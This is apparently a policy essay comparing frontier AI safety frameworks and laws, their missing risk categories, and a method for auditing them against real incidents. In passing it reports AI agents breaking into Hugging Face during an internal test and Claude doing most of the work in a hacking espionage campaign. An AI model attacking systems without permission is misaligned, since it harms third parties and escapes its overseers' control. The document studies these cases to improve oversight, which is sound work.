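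At least one precaution does follow from the Critical level. OpenAI's new monitoring already covered training and tests in which powerful models used tools. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, the company extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, including ordinary office work. This is a smaller effect than delaying a release, but it is much more clearly connected to the category.

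The category also made OpenAI's response more predictable. In April 2025, 16 months before Astra's results, a customer or regulator could read that Critical hacking ability would interrupt development. Anthropic's policy didn't indicate that the company would withhold a model for the same reason, and it doesn't specify what would make the company do so again. For example, readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic would release a next model that is 10% better than Mythos Preview at finding software flaws.

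Even a defined category doesn't make a developer's commitments fully predictable. OpenAI can lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm the danger rigorously, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. GLM 5.3, a rival model, is available without such safeguards and, according to the security commentary, is as capable as Mythos 5. If OpenAI concluded that GLM 5.3 was also as capable as Astra, it might have grounds to relax some precautions.

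The effect on reporting is larger. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering at least the threat models in its policy. Between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. A model that was much better only at hacking would trigger this duty if Anthropic decided that the skill increased one of those two risks, but not just because the model could help a criminal.

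The reports must also describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards Anthropic has promised. The August report revealed the missing biological filters for contractors in its chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and The Next Web called them the most serious matter in the report. Anthropic could choose to reveal a similar gap in its hacking filters, but there is no hacking chapter where readers would expect to find it.

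A chapter also gives outside reviewers something to examine. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that chapter for METR. The check was limited because the reviewers worked only from the internal report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Anthropic's report had no corresponding chapter for a hacking specialist to review.

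Anthropic's published goals sometimes follow the same list. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of building an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic met the goal in October, ahead of schedule, after comparing the system with bounties for breaking its biological weapons filters. The goal didn't cover filters against hacking, so meeting it gave little information about them.

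Written commitments also make it easier to show that a company has broken them. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished some tests three days after its own deadline (Anthropic, 2026). The delay hardly mattered, but staff could identify it because there was a deadline. Anthropic's employees can now report breaches of the scaling policy anonymously, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Neither process can show that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview too late or relaxed the restriction too soon, because the policy has no rule on such restrictions.

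The gap also affects Anthropic's promise to learn from competitors. The company promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if doing so would greatly reduce one of Anthropic's "prioritized risks" at comparable cost. If OpenAI developed a much better filter against hacking, Anthropic would probably want to copy it, but this promise wouldn't clearly require it to.

OpenAI's category doesn't give outsiders much power either. The 2025 critique of its framework argued that OpenAI had promised little, because it hadn't specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI judges its own tests and safeguards, and a critic who disagrees can quote the framework but can't enforce it. The category probably had little influence on whether either company restricted access in 2026. It had more influence on what others could expect beforehand and check afterwards. That would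 matter most if a future company wanted to release a dangerous model and no incident in the news discouraged it.

### Anthropic's reasons for a short list

Anthropic wants the scaling policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and it handles other dangers through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society. It still acts against hacking, though the policy's list of risks omits it. The company's September 2026 misuse report covers seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, fraud and surveillance, and describes activity that Anthropic disrupted. Concentrating on the most important catastrophic risks is a fairly persuasive reason for leaving out fraud, but a less persuasive one for leaving out hacking, which was dangerous enough for Anthropic to withhold its most capable model.

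Another reason is that thresholds have proved harder to apply than the company expected. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies finished.

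Hacking ability is easier to test than biological ability. An attack on a practice network either works or doesn't, and a team can try hundreds in an afternoon without any lab work. OpenAI at first couldn't rule out Critical ability, but reached a firm conclusion within 25 days. Breaking into test systems is still very different from causing a disaster, but the delays Anthropic met in biology are a weak reason to leave out hacking.

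Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses to build expensive safeguards while the rest continue, the least careful companies may set the pace. Some precautions may also be impossible for one company to take alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that nobody can yet reach the highest of its five security levels, which is meant to stop attacks by the most capable states.

This is a good argument against promising a safeguard that the company can't provide, but it doesn't explain why hacking has no category. For misalignment, the policy mainly commits Anthropic to describe its models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic could make the same promise about hacking without agreeing to halt development or achieve perfect security. Since the company already runs the tests and publishes many of the results in system cards, the extra work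 would be fairly small.

### When declaring a threshold crossed is expensive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that such a commitment can discourage honesty, because a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so means very costly precautions or even a pause. The public may then be misled about the danger. They present this as one of Anthropic's own reasons for rewriting the policy.

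A simple calculation shows how the incentive works. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *H* the harm that the required safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. A company that weighs only these will declare the threshold crossed when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *H*

If the harm is $2 billion and the safeguards cost $100 million, the company should act once it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If the safeguards cost $1.5 billion, it will wait until the chance is above 75%. The model and the danger are the same in both cases, but the more expensive safeguards make the company demand far more proof. A company that doesn't expect to pay for most of the harm itself will wait even longer.

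Anthropic's experience roughly fits this pattern. In May 2025 it was uncertain whether its models had crossed a threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it added the required protections anyway and later described them as feasible at reasonable cost. The threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work caused more trouble. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to argue in detail that it had dealt with the model's misalignment risks. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the threshold with a more demanding one.

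That sequence doesn't prove that cost affected the February decision. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its most capable new models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the same day, so it did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. Still, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the company had moved the threshold because it was in the wrong place or because it was about to become inconvenient.

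OpenAI's decision on Astra is partly a counterexample, since it declared a model Critical even though its framework called for a halt. The declaration was less disruptive than the framework suggests, because OpenAI believed by then that it had adequate safeguards. But the company had begun taking precautions on 7 August, when it knew only that it couldn't rule out Critical ability.

Other developers could make this a general rule. A company might have to publish its evidence and tighten security as soon as it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but halt only if it finds stronger evidence. The early duties would be light enough that staff would have little reason to dispute the results. They would also give outsiders time to object before the company made its final decision.

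Williams and Freund first reacted badly to Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, partly because dropping the pledge to pause makes it more likely that the company will release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after considering the alternatives, which were for Anthropic to keep the pledge and fall behind, or to use an escape clause in the old policy and argue that its models added little to the danger. Williams and Freund preferred that Anthropic openly admit it might not pause, provided it also improved its reporting. Their argument supports less demanding duties and fuller reports, and a hacking category could have included both.

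### Separate lists for the law

Anthropic keeps its voluntary scaling policy separate from its legal obligations. It addresses laws that define catastrophic risk differently, such as California's SB 53, in other documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. It also uses such documents to address New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code. Because SB 53 includes some autonomous cyberattacks and the Code includes cyber offence, Anthropic has to cover hacking in its legal documents even though its scaling policy doesn't.

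Anthropic also has a different list in mind for other developers. In a proposal for regulating frontier AI, Anthropic gives priority to catastrophic risks from four sources, one of which is offensive cyber operations. The company's two lists share some categories with each other and with the legal ones:

| Danger | Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic's proposal for regulation | SB 53's definition | EU Code's specified risks |
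|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | No | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated research | Yes | Yes, if it could increase the other risks | No | No |
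| Harmful manipulation | No | No | No | Yes |

Hacking is missing only from the list that Anthropic wrote for itself. This may be because the documents define "catastrophic" differently. SB 53 sets its thresholds for casualties and damage far below the scale of events that the scaling policy covers. A cyberattack that shut down a regional power grid could easily meet them and still be far too small for Anthropic's policy. But Anthropic's proposal also concerns catastrophic risk, and there the company considered hacking serious enough to name.

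Both of Anthropic's lists include automated research, but neither legal list does. An AI system that doubled the pace of research might injure nobody directly, so it would be hard to cover in a law that measures harm by casualties. Anthropic includes it because faster progress could make every other danger arrive sooner. Its voluntary policy therefore gives outsiders information about automated research that the law might not require.

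The legal documents have stronger enforcement behind them. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties from a large developer that fails to follow the framework it published under SB 53, but that law has no comparable penalty for breaking a promise that appears only in the scaling policy. Anthropic's compliance documents are therefore the best place to start for what it must do about hacking, though its fullest public account of misalignment is in the Risk Report.

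The reporting overlaps more than the lists of dangers do. Williams and Freund think the information in Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what companies must give regulators under SB 53 and the EU Code. But the public may not see those filings in full, so moving a danger from a voluntary policy to a compliance document can make it harder for outsiders to examine the evidence, even as the commitment becomes easier to enforce.

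These documents cover hacking unevenly. If a gang used an AI model to attack 300 hospitals and gang members directed every break-in, the attack would fit none of the four categories in Anthropic's scaling policy and would probably fall outside SB 53's definition too. The EU Code's cyber offence category doesn't exclude attacks directed by people, so a developer following the Code would have to consider this kind of attack when assessing the model.

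## Checking a scheme for missing harms

The example of a gang that attacks 300 hospitals shows which schemes leave out that harm, but someone had to invent it first. Real incidents are often better for finding gaps because they include harms that nobody on an evaluation team would have imagined. A team can use these incidents to audit its own scheme or one it has to judge.

### The procedure

1. **Collect incidents.** Take them from several kinds of source, such as companies' misuse reports, news stories and users' complaints. For each one, write down who acted, what the AI did and who suffered.
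2. **Ask four questions about each incident.** Does the scheme have a category that fits? Does it call for a test of the ability or behaviour involved? Does it set a threshold? Does anyone have to act once a model crosses that threshold?
3. **Imagine the incident a thousand times larger.** If the larger version fits the scheme, the original fell outside only because of its size. If it still doesn't fit, the scheme leaves out that kind of harm altogether.
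4. **Explain each blank.** Look for a written reason. Then look for another document that covers the harm, and check whether it has a test of its own or only a rule of use.

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. It gives the company grounds to close an account, but it doesn't measure how readily the model would help someone violate the policy. For instance, xAI banned pornographic depictions of real people, but Grok still generated images that undressed them.

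### Five incidents and five schemes

The table applies the first three steps to incidents from 2025 and 2026. It uses the texts in force in early December 2026: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, California's SB 53 and the EU Code. "All four" means a category, a test, a threshold and a commitment. Each cell describes how the scheme would treat such an incident, regardless of which company's model was involved.

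| Incident | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude, 2025 | All four | None | All four | Probably none, at any size | All four |
| Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, 2026 | None | None | Category, provisional threshold, and a test of a different skill | None, at any size | All four required, but OpenAI has no tiers |
| Cambodian scam gang, 2026 | None | None | None | None, at any size | Developer decides |
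| Break-in at Hugging Face, 2026 | All four for hacking skill | All four, with a duty mainly to report | Partly covered | Right kind, too small | All four |
| Loss of an AI companion, 2025 and 2026 | None | None | None | None, at any size | Developer decides |

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who used Claude to attack roughly thirty targets and got into a small number of them. The hackers chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack. Claude did most of the rest, though it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

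OpenAI's framework covers hacking well, because its High level includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind also has a hacking threshold, but its promises have weakened. Stelling and colleagues found that its framework's wording on safety cases (the company's arguments that a model is safe enough) changed from "will be updated" in version 2.0 to "may be updated if deemed necessary" in version 3.0. Under the EU Code, developers must always assess the risk of cyber offence.

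Anthropic's cell is blank because its policy has no hacking category. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if no person meaningfully supervises it. People made several critical decisions in each attack, which looks like meaningful supervision, although a lawyer could point out that Anthropic called the campaign an attack "executed without substantial human intervention". A larger campaign run the same way would probably also fall outside the law.

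The influence campaigns are harder to classify. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local employees seem to have produced much of its published research, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators posed as seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), campaigns that planted stories in established media seem to have reached more people than those using fake social media accounts.

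Google DeepMind has a category for manipulation, but its experiment would probably have missed these campaigns. The experiment measures how much a model changes the attitudes and behaviour of people who encounter it. The operators used ChatGPT largely for office work, such as polishing articles and writing reports to their superiors, which doesn't require unusual persuasive skill. An auditor who finds a category that matches an incident should therefore check that the test measures what the AI did in that incident. The threshold for manipulation is also exploratory, so any promise tied to it is provisional.

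The EU Code requires developers to assess manipulation and set tiers for it, but the document OpenAI wrote for regulators has no such tiers. OpenAI's own framework, Anthropic's policy and SB 53 have no category for manipulation, even for large campaigns.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a gang in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to carry out investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. Meta's framework has a category for fraud, but the other three companies' frameworks don't. A thousand such gangs might do damage that OpenAI would count as severe, but its framework would still have no category for them. SB 53 doesn't cover the gang because people ran the scams and each victim is probably a separate incident. Under the EU Code, a developer could list fraud as a risk to public security, then decide that it isn't "systemic" because older models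 can write scam messages too.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits the most schemes. OpenAI has a hacking threshold and requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that is highly capable at hacking. Anthropic has a misalignment category, which mainly requires it to report. Google DeepMind has thresholds for hacking and for stealth, but none for how readily a model attacks something without permission. SB 53 covers models that evade their developer's control, and it excludes this incident only because the damage was limited.

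The EU Code covers the break-in as both cyber offence and loss of control. OpenAI's document for regulators may not cover it, because the agents were taking an internal test. The document applies to released models and only "in some cases" to models in internal use.

A full set of answers doesn't mean the precautions work. OpenAI had a category, tests, a threshold and a commitment before July 2026, and its agents still broke into another company.

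The last incident, OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025, had no attacker. Many users had become attached to the model. OpenAI brought it back after protests, then retired it for good in February 2026. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found about 8,500 Reddit posts about losing an AI companion, with peaks in those two months. Some writers used the language of bereavement. The posts are evidence of distress, but not of how many people became ill or how long the distress lasted.

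No framework in the table has a category for this harm, whatever its scale. Under the EU Code, a developer could treat it as a risk to public health, but would struggle to argue that it is specific to the most advanced models, since users were grieving for an older one.

### Decisions and oversights

An omission is easier to accept if it is deliberate and explained. OpenAI deliberately left out persuasion and named what would replace the category, but none of the replacements is a test with a threshold. One of them, investigating misuse, did stop the Iranian campaign, but OpenAI announced the bans about 15 months after the earliest article it found, which dates from July 2025.

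Anthropic's omission of hacking is different because the company tests for hacking outside its policy, though it hasn't published a reason for leaving it out. An auditor could reasonably record the omission as "probably deliberate, unexplained, tested elsewhere".

OpenAI's general reason for leaving less severe harms to its other safety measures could apply to fraud, but the framework doesn't mention fraud, so an outsider can't tell whether anyone considered it. A team auditing its own scheme can find out by asking the people who wrote it.

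The field seems to have overlooked the harm to users when a company retires an AI model they treat as a companion. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent of this harm in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. A usage rule couldn't address it, because the company's decision caused the harm and the users had broken no rule. The researchers instead point to better ways of retiring a model, such as giving advance notice, withdrawing it gradually and letting users keep a copy of old conversations.

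Companies rarely give written reasons for leaving out a harm. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 received more than 10% for explaining their exclusions. Cohere, which had the lowest overall score, did explain one decision. It rejected nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replication as categories because it considered the research on them immature. Critics may disagree, but they can respond to the stated reason.

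### Three larger studies

Stelling and colleagues checked company documents in the most detail. They adapted risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 criteria, scored twelve frameworks on each from 0% to 100%, and published their reasons for all 780 scores. The median was 18% overall and 16% for identifying risks. Nine companies scored 0% for looking for unknown kinds of risk. OpenAI did better in its earlier 2023 framework, which set up a workstream to find and add new categories.

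The scores depend on detail as well as breadth. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four areas of risk that the researchers suggested, but it scored 43% for its coverage of known risks, compared with 63% for OpenAI, which had divided the risks of autonomous models more finely. The study also measured whether a document described a process, not how good the process was. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions it assessed. SaferAI, the researchers' organisation, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

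Rowe and colleagues started from complaints instead of company policies. They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about harm from AI. The model then extracted short descriptions of the problems, merged similar ones, and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers deliberately gave the model no existing taxonomy to copy.

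Two researchers then compared the result with the 24 subdomains in MIT's taxonomy. The Reddit version fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three. It missed concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems, and it included cyberattacks but not weapons development. It also had categories that MIT's lacked, including unfair treatment of gig workers by pay algorithms, the work employees face when managers adopt AI too early, and grief over lost companions.

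The method picks up many irrelevant posts. In a check of 100 posts, the model caught 97% of those about AI harm, but 30% of the posts it selected were about something else. Nearly half of all the posts fell at least partly under "user frustration", which includes complaints about subscriptions. People also found the posts hard to sort. Two researchers who checked the category labels on 60 posts agreed only about 72% of the time before discussing them. A team filling in a table like the one above should therefore have two people do it separately and compare their answers.

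*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes a list of risks that the auditing firm Eticas developed while assessing more than fifty AI systems. The list has 70 subcategories, each narrow enough for a single test procedure. For each risk, the firm records the ways it can arise. For example, a model can leak personal information by repeating what a user typed, by recalling its training data, or by mixing up two customers' data. Eticas has tests for the first two and lists the third without one, so anyone planning an audit can see that a test is missing.

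Galdon Clavell and colleagues also explain why a comparison with an outside list of harms has to start from that list. If a team instead looks for a match for each of its own categories, it will never find the harms those categories leave out. The researchers started from the 12 risk areas in NIST AI 600-1, a US government guide to the risks of generative AI. Their taxonomy covered seven directly and four partly, and lacked one, intellectual property. They left that gap because an audit of a system can't settle copyright or patent questions, and they think telling users so is more useful than claiming a weak match.

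Much of the Eticas taxonomy still lacks tests. Eticas classes 38 of the 70 subcategories as "emerging", and it has run the whole process from test to grade in only two of the five main areas. The firm, which sells audits, keeps most of its grading thresholds private, so outsiders can check the list of subcategories more easily than the grades.

### What incident records miss

Incident records contain only harms that have happened and that someone noticed. A company's own records are narrower. Anthropic could see what the spies did with Claude, but not what they did with other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. One company might see only a request to translate a friendly message, while another sees the fake investment site the message advertises. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian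 gang after a lead from WhatsApp, so even a company that looks for fraud may need an outside tip to find it.

Public databases depend on what people report. The OECD's monitor lists more than 17,000 incidents, but it takes them from news outlets. Reddit posts include harms too small for the news, but Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, and more than 70% of the posts that Rowe and colleagues studied concerned harm to the writer. People also can't report harm they don't know about, and a woman rejected for a job by a biased model may never learn that a model was involved.

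Counting complaints also excludes rare harms. Rowe and colleagues found some posts on the subjects their taxonomy missed, but too few to justify a category. Counting is sensible for a company deciding which common problem to fix first, but it is a poor way to look for catastrophes.

The worst harms may have no records. Suppose a disaster that could kill millions has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance that a database covering three years has no entry for it is 0.99³, or about 97%, and for ten years it is still about 90%. An evaluation team that took the lack of an entry as reassurance would be ignoring the danger.

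A team should add invented cases to the real ones, because frontier frameworks concentrate on dangers that haven't happened yet, and an audit that used only past incidents would make them look worse than they are. For example, an engineered pandemic would fit a category in all five schemes, which a table of real incidents can't show. A coup by an AI company's own executives would have no category in most of the schemes. Outside taxonomies are a good source of such cases, especially the subjects in them that ordinary users rarely mention.

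### Long lists and short lists

A team that adds a category for every gap it finds will soon have more categories than it can test. Galdon Clavell and colleagues report that even a comprehensive audit usually covers only ten to thirty of their subcategories. They think MIT's database is too large for planning an audit, and that another taxonomy, with 314 types of risk, takes too much work to apply.

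Expert time is the most obvious limit. Suppose a company has 400 weeks of specialists' time a year. It can spend 100 weeks on each of four categories, but only ten on each of 40. Ten weeks might be enough for a set of automated questions but not for a good laboratory trial.

Less time usually means weaker tests, and a weak test can be more misleading than no test. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give an example using published results for an early version of GPT-4. When researchers asked the model for an email address it had been given in confidence, it revealed the address 0% of the time. The rate rose to 51% when the prompt included one example of a model revealing such information, and to 84% with three examples. A hurried team might run only the first test and wrongly record that the model protects personal information.

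More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, four tests will produce at least one about 19% of the time, and forty tests about 87% of the time. If any alarm can delay a release, staff will get used to explaining alarms away, including real ones.

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". A release report that marks 40 categories "low risk" looks more reassuring than one that marks four, even if nobody spent more than a day on most of the 40.

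These are good arguments for having few thresholds and few expensive tests, but much weaker arguments against writing a harm down. A line in a register takes a few minutes to write and shows readers that the company knows about the harm and hasn't tested for it. A team could keep a long register, run cheap tests on some entries, and attach thresholds to only a few. With each cheap test's result, the team should report how hard the testers tried, for example "plain requests only". OpenAI's research categories are a limited version of this middle level, but they include only abilities that could contribute to severe harm.

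Using several divisions at once also takes less work than it seems. A team can organise its tests by capability, then check the register for omissions, once by actor and once by victim. Checking by victim might have revealed the people who lost a companion, and checking by actor might have revealed the company's own executives. Neither check requires new departments or a second set of tests.

Searching continuously for unknown risks takes more work, because somebody has to do it all year. Meta has gone furthest among the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied. It plans regular threat-modelling exercises and workshops, and promises to design new tests when these reveal new threats. The researchers still criticised Meta for acting on a new risk only when a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, which might miss harmful abilities below that level. Software like Rowe and colleagues'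 can detect a new complaint within days and takes little effort to rerun, but someone has to separate the serious problems from the billing disputes. Neither approach replaces asking biologists, police officers or nurses what worries them.

Searching for missing harms is of little use if nobody has to update the list. OpenAI reviews its tracked categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information", but sets no date for these reviews. Brundage and colleagues propose a stricter system for audits, with regular reviews, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and findings that expire when their assumptions no longer hold.

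Blanks could expire in the same way if a team that decides not to test for a harm writes down what would change its mind. For fraud, that might be a month in which outside companies find more scam gangs on its service than its own investigators do. When OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, it could have promised to reconsider once a model out-persuaded skilled humans. The experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford would then have triggered a review in June 2026.
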